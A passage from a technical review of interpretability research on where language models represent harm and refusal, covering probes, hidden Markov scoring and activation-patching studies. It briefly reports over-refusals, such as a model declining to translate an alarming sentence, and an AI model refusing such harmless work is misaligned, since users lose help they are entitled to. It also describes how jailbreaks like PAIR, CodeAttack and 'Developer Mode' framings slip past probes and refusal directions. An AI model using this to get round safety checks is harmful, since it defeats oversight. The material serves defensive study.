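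A wider probe can represent more directions, but it learns to use them only if they help classify its training prompts. Those prompts were all plain, and a probe can separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones without learning how framed prompts differ from either.

Doda's measurements of the hidden states fit this explanation. The compression step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, and the probe is blind to any part of the state that is perpendicular to all of the matrix's rows. If $\Pi_W$ projects a vector onto the space those rows span, the share of a direction $d$ that the probe can detect is

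$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}.$$

The probes' 64 dimensions captured between 9.0 and 12.6 percent of the direction between plain harmful and harmless training prompts, but only between 2.4 and 3.5 percent of the direction from harmless prompts to the framed requests that the probes missed. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random choice of 64 would capture about 1.6 percent of a direction. The probes therefore detected almost nothing of what distinguished the missed prompts.

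The framed requests that the narrow probes did catch tended to be those whose final states still resembled those of plain harmful requests. These figures are for the narrow probes, and a 1,024-number probe may miss different requests.

### Looking along the whole prompt

Doda then applied the same probes to every position in the prompt. Among the framed requests that the final-position probe had missed, token matching could locate the original request in 87 for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo3. These were 35 to 55 percent of the misses. In all of them, the probe's score crossed the detection threshold somewhere in the original request. For Llama, the highest score in the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final position.

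The same probe also fires on harmless text, so these results may not show that the model detects the harm at the request and loses the signal by the end of the prompt. When Doda took the highest score over all positions, the probe flagged every jailbreak prompt and every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on both the XSTest prompts and the missed harmful requests.

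A high score somewhere in the request is weak evidence that the model detected harm, because the probe was trained only on final positions and its output at other positions may mean little. A fairer comparison would put harmless requests in the same templates and score the same stretch of text, but Doda did not report one. A smaller control gives some support to the idea that the signal fades. For plain harmful requests, the score was high over the request and stayed high at the final position, averaging between 0.889 and 0.996.

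Doda next modelled how the hidden states change along the user's message. The method reduces each state to 64 numbers and describes the sequence with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence switches between a few underlying conditions, two in this case, each with its own typical values. One such model learned from plain harmful prompts and another from plain harmless ones. If the harmful model gives a new sequence of $T$ states the probability $P_1$ and the harmless model gives it $P_0$, the sequence's score is

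$$s = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P_1}{P_0},$$

which is positive when the harmful model fits better. Doda set the threshold on the training prompts alone.

This method caught between 89.8 and 94.5 percent of the framed requests that the final-position probe had missed: 236 of 250 in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It flagged fewer harmless XSTest prompts than the original probe did, at 9.5 percent in Llama, 15.0 percent in Mistral and 6.0 percent in OLMo3.

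The states along the message contain information that separates the missed prompts from harmless ones, but that information may reflect the jailbreak template as much as the harm. Jailbreak templates are long and unusual, and none of the harmless test prompts used one, so a method that flagged every prompt in a jailbreak template would also score well. Doda found only weak to moderate correlations between a prompt's length and its score within each dataset, but differences in length and style between datasets could still have affected the scores.

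Doda also did not record which of the framed requests the models refused. If the final position mainly reflects the coming response, as Zhao and colleagues found for plain requests, most of the misses should be prompts that the models answered. Recording the responses would test this.

### Harm at the input, refusal in the output

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) compared harm and refusal at positions much further apart. The study used Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Like many multilingual models, it often complies with a request in one language but refuses the same request in another.

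One study derived a harm direction from the input that separates 100 harmful prompts from closely matched harmless ones, in English and five Indian languages. It also derived a refusal direction, which separates refusals from compliant answers, from the point in the output where the model gives its verdict. At layer 11 of 19, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.04 and 0.15 in all six languages.

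The harm directions for different languages, in contrast, were nearly the same. At the same layer, their average similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model's uneven refusals do not come from a failure to detect harm. But they also measured a larger difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. Weaker detection in those languages could therefore still contribute to the uneven refusals.

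They then tested both directions as interventions. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 at each generation step turned 65 percent of harmful compliant answers into refusals and caused refusals on only 4 percent of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size turned about 13 percent of those compliant answers into refusals. The refusal direction separated refusals from compliance well, but adding it produced at most one refusal in five attempts.

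Five attempts are too few for a firm estimate, but the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent refusal separately from harm. It also suggests that the place where refusal is easiest to read may be a poor place to cause it. The result does not show where in the prompt harm or refusal is represented, because the intervention acted on the output and a long stretch of reasoning separated the two readings. The directions differ in what they contrast as well as in position, so position alone may not explain their low similarity.

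### Present but unused

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a direct example of a model that holds information but does not act on it. They put 129 two-choice questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance.

The model still represented the right answer. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, which on its own would have suggested nearly perfect accuracy.

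Goel and colleagues traced the failure to attention. Each attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at every earlier position, and takes the most information from the best matches. Certain heads normally pick out the correct option this way. When the user stated a harmful purpose, a refusal feature in the query interacted with harm-detection features in the keys and reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 percent, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads also worked.

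Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may detect harm across many layers, whereas the refusal feature can be switched off at a single layer.

These results are preliminary, and giving a wrong answer is different from refusing, but the results show how both hypotheses could be partly right. Up to the middle layers, the facts and the signs of harm stayed at separate earlier positions, as the distributed hypothesis predicts, while a single feature at the reading position controlled how the model used them.

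A refusal signal can also be present without producing a refusal. Chua and colleagues examined prompts from PAIR, an attack that rewrites a harmful request until the model complies. The successful prompts still activated the refusal direction at the template tokens at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Training may determine how strongly a readable direction affects behaviour. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much larger effect. A direction can thus distinguish harmful from harmless text before the model has learned to refuse on that basis.

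### What a failed probe shows

A probe may detect nothing because it tests for the wrong pattern. Chua and colleagues also tested CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as computer code. When the attack succeeded, neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction was active at the positions where the researchers had found them for plain requests. But a separate harmfulness direction, computed from answers, became moderately active during the first 32 tokens of the answer.

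Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful. But the direction may be responding to the harmful words in the answer, which are new text. The lack of signal at the prompt is also ambiguous, because the directions came from plain requests and a model could represent harm in code along another direction at the same position. Doda's probes similarly barely detected what distinguished the framed requests they missed.

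A probe's score can mislead even when the probe works as intended. Yeo and colleagues trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on reworded harmful prompts that the models had answered. They wanted to measure refusal, so they counted "harmless" as the correct label for these prompts. An ordinary probe on Llama's hidden states scored 3 percent because it labelled nearly all of them harmful. A probe on the refusal features alone scored 66 percent.

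The 3 percent does not prove that harm remained readable after the rewording, because the ordinary probe may have labelled almost everything harmful. A control probe on random features scored 1 percent, apparently for that reason.

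## Swapping hidden states at matching positions

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information a probe can find in its hidden states. In the basic version, the experimenter copies each state from one run into the same position in another run. Copying one position's state into many others is a separate technique.

### The patching algorithm

The experimenter starts with two prompts that have the same number of tokens, one that the model refuses (such as "How do I make a bomb?") and one that it answers (such as "How do I make a cake?"). The experimenter then copies hidden states from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient.

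1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the hidden state at every layer and position.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a set of positions $S$.
3. Run the model on the recipient prompt up to layer $\ell$, then overwrite its states at the positions in $S$ with the donor's.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the pass with this mixture of states.
5. Measure refusal, and repeat for other layers and positions.

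Let $m$ be any measure of refusal, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". The normalised score is

$$E_{\ell,S} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the recipient to the donor's value. If the donor scores 6, the recipient −4 and the patched run 1, then $E$ is 5/10, or 0.5. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* applies this formula to differences in logits, while *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to probabilities.

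A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the answers change. In the example, the patched run favours "Sorry", so the model would probably refuse. With a donor at 2 and a recipient at −8, the same score would put the patched run at −3, which still favours "Sure". The choice of measure can also change which positions look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that the last token of the subject's name looked more important to GPT-2 XL's recall of a fact when they measured probabilities than when they measured logit differences.

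The architecture guarantees some results. The two runs have identical states before the first token that differs between the prompts, so swapping those states has no effect. If the experimenter copies the donor run's states at every position in one layer, all later layers compute exactly what they did in the donor run, so the score for the first word is 1. A high score is therefore informative only if the patch leaves out some positions where the runs differ.

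A result needs to specify positions as well as layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* copied hidden states from harmless prompts into harmful ones, one layer at a time, using 256 pairs. The effect peaked in late layers in all three model families tested. But the paper's formula has no index for position, so the results show how the effect varies by layer but not where in the prompt it arises.

Some experimenters use random noise instead of a second prompt, but noise often does not change the behaviour. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added noise to images that models had correctly judged unsafe, only 28 of 66 judgements changed.

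### Adding refusal and removing it

If copying states from a refused prompt into an answered one makes the model refuse, those states were sufficient to cause a refusal in that prompt. If copying in the opposite direction removes a refusal, the original states were necessary for that refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and stress that neither result implies the other. The best evidence for a localised mechanism would be a positive result in both directions, at the same positions and layer.

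Necessity tests can understate how much a component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which contribute little until another head is disabled and then compensate for part of the loss. In one study they cite, backup heads restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. If positions in a prompt can compensate for each other in the same way, a model may still refuse after a patch at a position that normally contributes a lot to the refusal.

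Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. The bomb and cake questions both ask for instructions, so swapping their states cannot show where the model represents that fact, even if refusal depends on it.

### An early map of Llama 2

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early write-up of experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, mapped how the effect of patching varied by position and layer. It used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all worded "Tell me how to make a …", and copied hidden states from harmful runs into harmless ones. The measure was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

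Unsurprisingly, two of the strongest effects were in early layers at the object, where the copy essentially turns "pie" into "bomb", and in late layers at the last token, which directly determines the first word of the answer. The map also showed an effect in layers 5 to 15 at a template token, the opening bracket of the tag that closes the user's message.

When the experimenters copied the bracket's state at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". It still represented the request as about a pie, so the copied state carried a signal of harm or refusal but not the harmful object. This supports the idea that template tokens collect such a signal. But every instruction ended with the object, so the bracket came almost immediately after the harmful word. The signal might form soon after a harmful word whether or not the next tokens belong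 to the template.

Most of the effect at the bracket came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying the outputs of six of these heads produced an answer that offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution produced a clear refusal. In a comment below the write-up, the experimenters reported that the model still firmly refused harmful requests when they gave the six heads their outputs from a harmless prompt, or disabled them. The heads were therefore sufficient for refusal at double strength but not necessary, so Llama 2 probably had other routes to refusal.

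### The token after the harmful phrase

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* looked more closely at the positions after a harmful word. It began with a pair of questions, one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, and copied hidden states from the bomb run into the cake run in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, three consecutive layers at a time.

As in Llama 2, swapping the hidden state at the harmful word had a strong effect from the shallow layers onwards. The question mark that followed had almost no effect in shallow layers but the strongest effect in middle layers. The effect weakened over the next tokens and partly recovered at the final position. Across 40 pairs, the effect again peaked just after the harmful word, and the most effective layers were deeper for tokens nearer the end of the prompt.

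It then used 160 pairs to compare the refusal onset, the token just after the harmful phrase, with the final position in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When the copy covered one position and three layers, the refusal rate in Llama peaked at over 60 percent for the onset and about 30 percent for the final position. The onset also gave a higher refusal rate when the copy covered three positions, but the final position gave a slightly higher rate with six.

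The paper attributes this reversal to overlap with the refusal onset, because the six-token window extends backwards from the final position and the test prompts were short. In a Qwen-style template with five tokens after the user's message, the window would include the question mark in "How do I make a bomb?", which is the refusal onset. The six-token result is therefore weak evidence about the final position alone.

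The one-token result is evidence against the strictest localised hypothesis, in which a single state at the final position determines whether the model refuses. But a change at the onset can spread through attention to every later position in the prompt, whereas a change at the final position can affect only that position and the answer. Swapping the state at the onset may cause more refusals because it affects more of the later computation, even if refusal is not determined there.

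Some copied states made the model begin its answer with "I'm" but continue with "happy" instead of "sorry", which the paper did not count as a refusal. Copying the final position's state after the last layer fixes the first word of the answer but leaves nothing that later words can attend to. A first-word score would therefore have favoured the final position more. The paper tested only whether copying states could add a refusal, and it describes its evidence as being about sufficiency.

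### From a changed word to the final position

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues mapped this movement most completely, although they studied safety judgements instead of refusals. They asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether a request was safe in the situation shown in an image, and the models had to answer "Yes" or "No". The requests came in pairs that differed by one word. At a cliff edge, for example, standing *behind* the railing is safe but standing *beyond* it is not.

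The study copied states from the safe run into the unsafe run at the changed word, at the text after it and at the final position. Together these cover every position where the two runs can differ. In all three models, the changed word carried the judgement in early layers, the text after it did so in middle layers, and the final position did so in later layers. The study calls the point where the final position takes over the handoff layer:

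$$h^* = \min\left\{h : \bar{E}_{h,\{\text{final}\}} > 0.5\right\},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average score over the pairs that the model judged correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this was layer 45 of 64.

In a range of middle layers, therefore, neither the changed word nor the final position held most of the information that decided whether the model refused. The text after the changed word includes the rest of the request and most of the template, so a high score for this whole group does not show whether a few template tokens would have been enough.

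The models answered factual questions about the images in the same three stages. They may therefore move information towards the end of the prompt when answering questions in general, not just when making safety decisions. A similar study of refusal would need to compare it with harmless decisions to show that refusal has its own route.

### Replacing the end of the prompt

In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) patched hidden states in Qwen3.5-VL-27B to study refusals, using only text prompts. The model sometimes refused a prompt that contained a harmful statement but accepted it when the statement was rephrased as a question. They found seven such cases in their first two sets of prompts. They copied hidden states from the accepted question into the refused statement to test whether the replaced states were necessary for the refusal.

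| Positions replaced | Refusals removed, layers 51–54 | Refusals removed, layer 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Final position only | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| All 22 from the punctuation mark to the end | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

On a separate set with seven more cases, replacing the hidden states at all 22 positions at layer 52 again removed every refusal, while replacing only the one at the punctuation mark removed none.

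The perfect result for the 22 positions may be weak evidence of localisation. In the paper's opening example, the statement and the question differ only in the final punctuation mark. For such a pair, the two runs differ only at those 22 positions, so replacing the hidden states there must reproduce the question's first-word probabilities.

The smaller patches are more informative. By layer 51, replacing the punctuation mark's state no longer made a difference, presumably because later positions had already taken up its information. Replacing the state at the final position was enough in just over half the cases. In the others, the remaining positions near the end must also have contributed, either to the first word or to later words in the answer.

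Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could restore refusal. They added "Yes" after the question, so that the prompt again endorsed the harmful statement. In 13 cases, the model refused the original statement but accepted both the question and this version. Copying the statement's states into the last 21 positions at layer 52 restored refusal in 12 of the 13. The question mark and the "Yes" came before those positions and kept their own states, so the architecture did not guarantee this result. Matched changes in random directions restored refusal in none.

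A further test on the same 13 cases shows when the deciding information reaches the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues replaced the hidden states at only the last two positions, at each of the model's 64 layers, and measured how much of the difference in first-word logits this removed.

| Layer | Median share of the difference removed | Cases where the first word changed to the refused prompt's |
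|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | At most 0.03 | 0 of 13 |
| 33 | 0.13 | 0 of 13 |
| 37 | 0.40 | 4 of 13 |
| 45 | 0.47 | 6 of 13 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 8 of 13 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 9 of 13 |
| 52 | 0.88 | 12 of 13 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 13 of 13 |

Almost none of the information had reached the last two positions by layer 24, and most of it arrived between layers 33 and 51. About half had arrived by layer 45, the handoff layer that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found in another Qwen model with 64 layers. The two studies used different tasks and scores, so the close match may be partly luck, but both suggest that the final position becomes decisive only about two thirds of the way through the model. A study of layer 52 alone would therefore find refusal mostly localised at the end of the prompt, even though almost none of it is there at layer 24.

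### Restoring refusal with a few small changes

These experiments use pairs of prompts whose tokens line up, at least near the end. But a jailbreak prompt may surround a one-line request with hundreds of words of instructions. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduced a method called LOCA for such cases. The donor is a plain harmful request that the model refuses, and the recipient is a jailbreak version of it that the model answers.

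LOCA matches the template tokens one to one, because they are the same in both prompts. It then repeats or skips hidden states from the plain user message to match the length of the jailbreak message. If the plain message had 10 tokens and the jailbreak 30, each plain state would be used at three jailbreak positions.

Each patch changes only a small part of a state. LOCA takes a dictionary of directions from a sparse autoencoder and copies the donor's value along one direction $v$ of length 1, leaving the rest of the recipient's state alone:

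$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \left(v \cdot (h^{\text{donor}}_{M(i)} - h_i)\right)v,$$

where $M(i)$ is the donor position matched to position $i$.

Testing every combination of position and direction would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each patch as

$$d(i,v) = \left(v \cdot \nabla_{h_i} D\right)\left(v \cdot (h^{\text{donor}}_{M(i)} - h_i)\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the recipient's first-word probabilities are from the donor's. The first factor is how quickly $D$ changes as the state moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move it. LOCA makes the change with the lowest value, which should reduce $D$ the most, then recalculates the estimates and repeats.

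In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes in early layers. It needed about nine changes in Gemma-3-27B from layer 36 onwards, ten in Qwen3-8B at layer 22 and twelve in Gemma-2-2B at layer 10. Two earlier methods, which average their estimates over all positions, usually failed even after 20 changes.

LOCA chose different positions at different layers. In Llama, it mostly chose tokens in the user's message at layer 3 and had no strong preference at layer 7. At layer 15 it favoured template tokens, and almost all its choices were punctuation or template tokens. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar shift.

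The user's message here includes the jailbreak's framing, so the results do not separate the request from the text around it. In one prompt that told the model to act in a "Developer Mode", the first change at layer 3 fell on part of the framing, an instruction to make up missing information. At layer 11, two changes were enough for the same prompt. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template token "assistant", and the other weakened a feature for coding requests at a punctuation mark in the message. The shift towards punctuation is partly because Kumar and Ahuja counted every template token as punctuation.

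LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the message tokens at random and kept only the template tokens matched. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can serve as a donor. If so, the information is spread redundantly over the plain request, even though a few changes are enough to restore refusal in the jailbreak.

Six changes are few for a prompt with hundreds of tokens, which supports localisation at a handful of positions. But LOCA searches the whole prompt and chooses new positions each time, so its success does not show that the same positions control refusal in every prompt.

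LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the answer's first word matches the refusal's. This check is uninformative when the jailbroken answer and the refusal already start with the same word, as they did for 10 percent of the pairs in Llama and 5.5 percent in Gemma-2-2B. One jailbreak told the model to begin with the heading "I. Sonnet", so its answer opened with the same "I" as the refusal "I cannot" but gave the harmful material further down. When Kumar and Ahuja judged full answers for 50 Llama prompts, LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods.

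### Single heads and groups of heads

Experimenters can also patch the output of one attention head instead of the whole hidden state. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* did this at the final position in Llama-3.1-8B, copying head outputs from answered prompts into refused ones. None of the ten refusals of harmful requests changed. The paper also tested 49 over-refusals, in which the model had declined a harmless task such as translating an alarming sentence. The three strongest heads, in layers 29 and 30, each turned only 3 of the 49 into answers.

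The sample of harmful requests is small. A head that reverses one refusal in five on average would still have about an 11 percent chance of reversing none out of ten. The paper treats the results as a rough indication that refusal is distributed and warns against reading the rates as precise effects.

Weak effects from single heads are compatible with refusal being localised at the final position. A hidden state adds up the contributions of many heads over many layers, so replacing one contribution may do little even when replacing the whole state would change whether the model refuses.

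Groups of heads can have larger effects. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) swapped the outputs of a group of heads that detect harm and measured how strongly a second group, the refusal heads, contributed to the refusal direction. In five of six models, copying outputs from a neutral prompt into a harmful one removed 19.5 to 34.6 percent of the difference between the two runs. Copying in the opposite direction produced 39.4 to 70.6 percent of that difference.

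In these models, as with the six heads in Llama 2, a refusal signal was easier to add than to remove, which one would expect if several routes can each contribute to refusal. The experiment measured the output of the refusal heads, so a change there does not necessarily mean that the model's answer changed.

### When harmless prompts restore refusal

A restored refusal does not prove that the patch transferred information about harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested this in runs where an attack had made the model comply with harmful requests. Replacing a hidden state with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal every time, but so did using an average from harmless prompts. The paper concludes that both patches disrupted the attack's effect and the model then returned to refusing.

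Disruption is most plausible as an explanation when the recipient is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, as in LOCA. It probably does not explain LOCA's results on its own, because the earlier methods also made up to 20 changes and usually failed. But Kumar and Ahuja report no test with a harmless donor, and the success of random matching makes such a test more important. Disruption is a weaker explanation for the Llama 2 map and *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, because the model normally answers a question about a pie or a cake, so disrupting it would not restore a refusal.

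## Copying hidden states between one position and many

When an experimenter copies a hidden state to the same position in another run, it replaces a similar state that the model would have computed there. When the experimenter copies one state to several positions, or merges several states into one, the new states no longer match the ones they replace. In a study from April 2026, Ganguli and Moraffah used both kinds of copy to test whether the information behind a harmful answer is localised or spread over the prompt. They concluded that it is concentrated at the end of the prompt.

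### The indirect effect

The study covers six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four are base models, which were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or refuse. The other two are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an instruction-tuned Llama, which the paper lists as the 1B version in its set-up but the 3B version in its results.

Each harmful prompt comes from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and is paired with a harmless version that a language model made by changing a few keywords. For example, "Teach children how to access and use firearms" becomes a request about computers, and a script to "exploit" software vulnerabilities becomes a script to "identify" them.

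The harmless run is the donor and the harmful run is the recipient. Let $P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ be the model's next-token probabilities after the harmful and harmless prompts, and let $P_{hf}^*(M)$ be the probabilities after the harmful prompt when harmless states replace some part $M$ of the model. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of their differences over the vocabulary,

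$$|P - Q| = \sum_{w}|P(w) - Q(w)|,$$

and the indirect effect is the amount by which the patch reduces the distance to the harmless run:

$$IE(M) = |P_{hf} - P_{hl}| - |P_{hf}^*(M) - P_{hl}|.$$

Suppose the model assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 on the harmful prompt, and the reverse on the harmless prompt. The first term, the baseline gap, is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If a patch changes the harmful run's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the remaining distance is 0.4, so the IE is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The IE would be 0 if the patch made no difference, and negative if it moved the probabilities further from the harmless run.

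The IE can never exceed the baseline gap, and the study does not divide by that gap. An IE of 0.2 could therefore mean that copying closed all of a gap of 0.2 or a tenth of a gap of 2. This affects the study's comparison of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without AdaSteer, a defence that adjusts hidden states. With AdaSteer, the average IE over the model's layers fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. Ganguli and Moraffah take this to mean that the defended model's components have less influence on its output, but the IE would also fall if the defence had made the two runs' next-word probabilities more alike.

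### Four kinds of patch

Ganguli and Moraffah split the prompt's tokens into four equal groups by position to compare parts of the prompt. They used four kinds of patch, which differ in what the experimenter copies and where.

| Patch | Taken from the harmless run | Overwritten in the harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Token-to-token | The state at one position | The same position |
| Group-to-group | The states in one quarter | The same quarter |
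| Token-to-group | The state at one position | Every position in its quarter |
| Group-to-token | One state that combines a whole quarter | A single position |

If each word is one token, the final quarter of the eight-word prompt "Teach children how to access and use firearms" is "use firearms". A token-to-token patch could replace the state at "firearms" with the harmless state at "computers". A token-to-group patch would write the "computers" state over both "use" and "firearms". A group-to-token patch would merge the harmless states at "use" and "computers" and write the result over only "firearms".

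Ganguli and Moraffah say that the group patches use "aggregated" activations but do not give a formula. For group-to-group patches, the natural reading is that each state in the quarter replaces its counterpart. Group-to-token patches need a rule for merging, and the simplest is the average over the group $G$:

$$\bar{h}_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} h_i.$$

The rule for merging hidden states can greatly affect the result. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compressed whole instructions into one hidden state. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they merged the layer-12 states of a prompt asking for the capital of a named country. They then wrote the merged state over a placeholder token at layer 2 while the model processed a second prompt, which contained a country's name but no instruction. With weights that increased along the prompt, the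 model gave the right capital 56.4 percent of the time. Using only the states at "capital", "city" and the final colon raised this to 80.2 percent, and combining the two rules raised it to 85.1 percent.

Averaging can also hide a signal that only a few positions carry. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* scored prompts along a direction that separates unsafe from safe ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one 90 percent of the time when the score came from the last position, but 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the paper first averaged the states over all positions.

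A group-to-token patch can succeed even when the information was originally spread across several positions. Ardoin and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the weights for merging the hidden states. Across eight tasks, the merged states gave 85.4 percent accuracy on test items, compared with 86.9 percent with the full instruction and 34.0 percent with the instruction masked. The words that defined each task were at separate positions, and merging combined their information.

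### The findings and the authors' reading

In every model, the final quarter had a much larger IE than the other three, mostly because its IE rose sharply in late layers. In early layers, the second and third quarters had small effects, averaging less than 0.05, and the first quarter had none. In middle layers, all four quarters were near zero.

Ganguli and Moraffah report three further comparisons, in words and without figures:

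- The highest IE from replacing one token's state was close to the highest from replacing a whole quarter.
- Copying one token's harmless state across its quarter gave a much smaller IE.
- Copying a whole quarter's combined state into one position gave about the same IE as an ordinary single-token patch.

They conclude that the information is localised at the end of the prompt, but that no single token carries the full effect. They base the second claim on the token-to-group result. They take the group-to-token result as a sign that the final quarter matters because information is concentrated there, not because many small contributions add up.

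### A toy model with four positions

A toy model makes it possible to check which of these results can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose a model has four positions, which together form one group, and reads a number $r_i$ from each. It reads +0.5 from a harmful state, −0.5 from a harmless state, and 0 from a state it cannot decode. Its output is a weighted sum,

$$y = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + w_3r_3 + w_4r_4.$$

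The weights are (0, 0, 0, 1) if the information is localised at the last position and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) if it is distributed. In both cases the harmful run gives 0.5 and the harmless run gives −0.5, so the baseline gap is 1. If a patch changes the output to $y^*$, then $IE = 1 - |y^* + 0.5|$.

The result also depends on whether all positions encode the signal the same way. If they do, the model can read a copied state at any position, but if each position has its own code, a state copied to another position counts as 0.

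In the distributed model with position-specific codes, copying the harmless state at position 4 to all four positions gives a readout of −0.5 at position 4 and 0 at the others. The output is therefore 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125, and the IE is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The table gives the IE for each case, using a plain average whenever a patch merges states.

| Patch | Localised, shared code | Localised, specific codes | Distributed, shared code | Distributed, specific codes |
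|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 4 to itself | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four, each to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 4 to all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| One position to all four, averaged over the choice of position | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Average of all four to position 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Comparing the first two rows distinguishes the hypotheses. If replacing one state has the same effect as replacing the whole group, the information is localised, and if it has a quarter of the effect, the information is distributed. Replacing the whole group gives 1 in every column, so that result can't distinguish the hypotheses without the single-position result.

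Copying one state across the group mainly tests whether the positions share a code. Averaged over every choice of source position, the IE is 1 with a shared code and 0.625 with position-specific codes, whatever the weights. A reduced token-to-group effect is therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

The same is true of comparing a group-to-token patch with a single-token patch. With a shared code, the two patches have equal effects under both hypotheses (1 and 1, or 0.25 and 0.25). With specific codes, the group-to-token effect is 62.5 percent of the single-token effect under both. Ganguli and Moraffah's finding that the two effects are about equal therefore does not distinguish concentration from a sum of small contributions.

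Their results also don't fit any one column, because the reduced token-to-group effect suggests specific codes while the nearly equal group-to-token effect suggests a shared one. The two effects could both occur if the combined state gave most of its weight to the last token. A group-to-token patch into the last position would then be nearly the same as an ordinary single-token patch and would add little new evidence.

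Late layers probably have position-specific codes, because the state at each position increasingly represents the word that should come next. In "access and use computers", the late-layer state at "use" mostly represents what might follow "use". Copying it to the last position would make the model predict the wrong kind of word, whether or not the state also carried a harm signal. The reduced token-to-group effect is therefore weak evidence that no single token carries the full effect. The close match between the best single-token patch and the best group patch suggests that one token can carry it.

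### A check that the results fail

Ganguli and Moraffah also replaced every hidden state in a layer at once. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, this patch must reproduce the harmless run exactly, so the IE should equal the baseline gap at every layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids such patches because this makes them uninformative.

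A whole-layer patch is still useful for checking the code. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran one on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in data tables, and recovered about 100 percent of the original prediction at every layer.

Ganguli and Moraffah instead report whole-layer effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last layer. For "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and a harmless version about a book, the IE in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27. They interpret the middle layers as passing information along and the negative value as a sign that the patch disrupted safety computations. Neither the near-zero effects nor the negative one would be possible if the patch replaced every state with its harmless counterpart.

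The predicted words also suggest that the replacement was incomplete, because the patched model was apparently still affected by the word "bomb". Before the patch, the most likely next token was "calor", which probably begins "calorimeter" (a bomb calorimeter is a laboratory instrument). After the patch, it was "shelter" at layers 22 and 24 and "shell" at layer 27, as in "bomb shelter" and "bombshell". A complete replacement would have produced the same word at every layer, the most likely one after "book".

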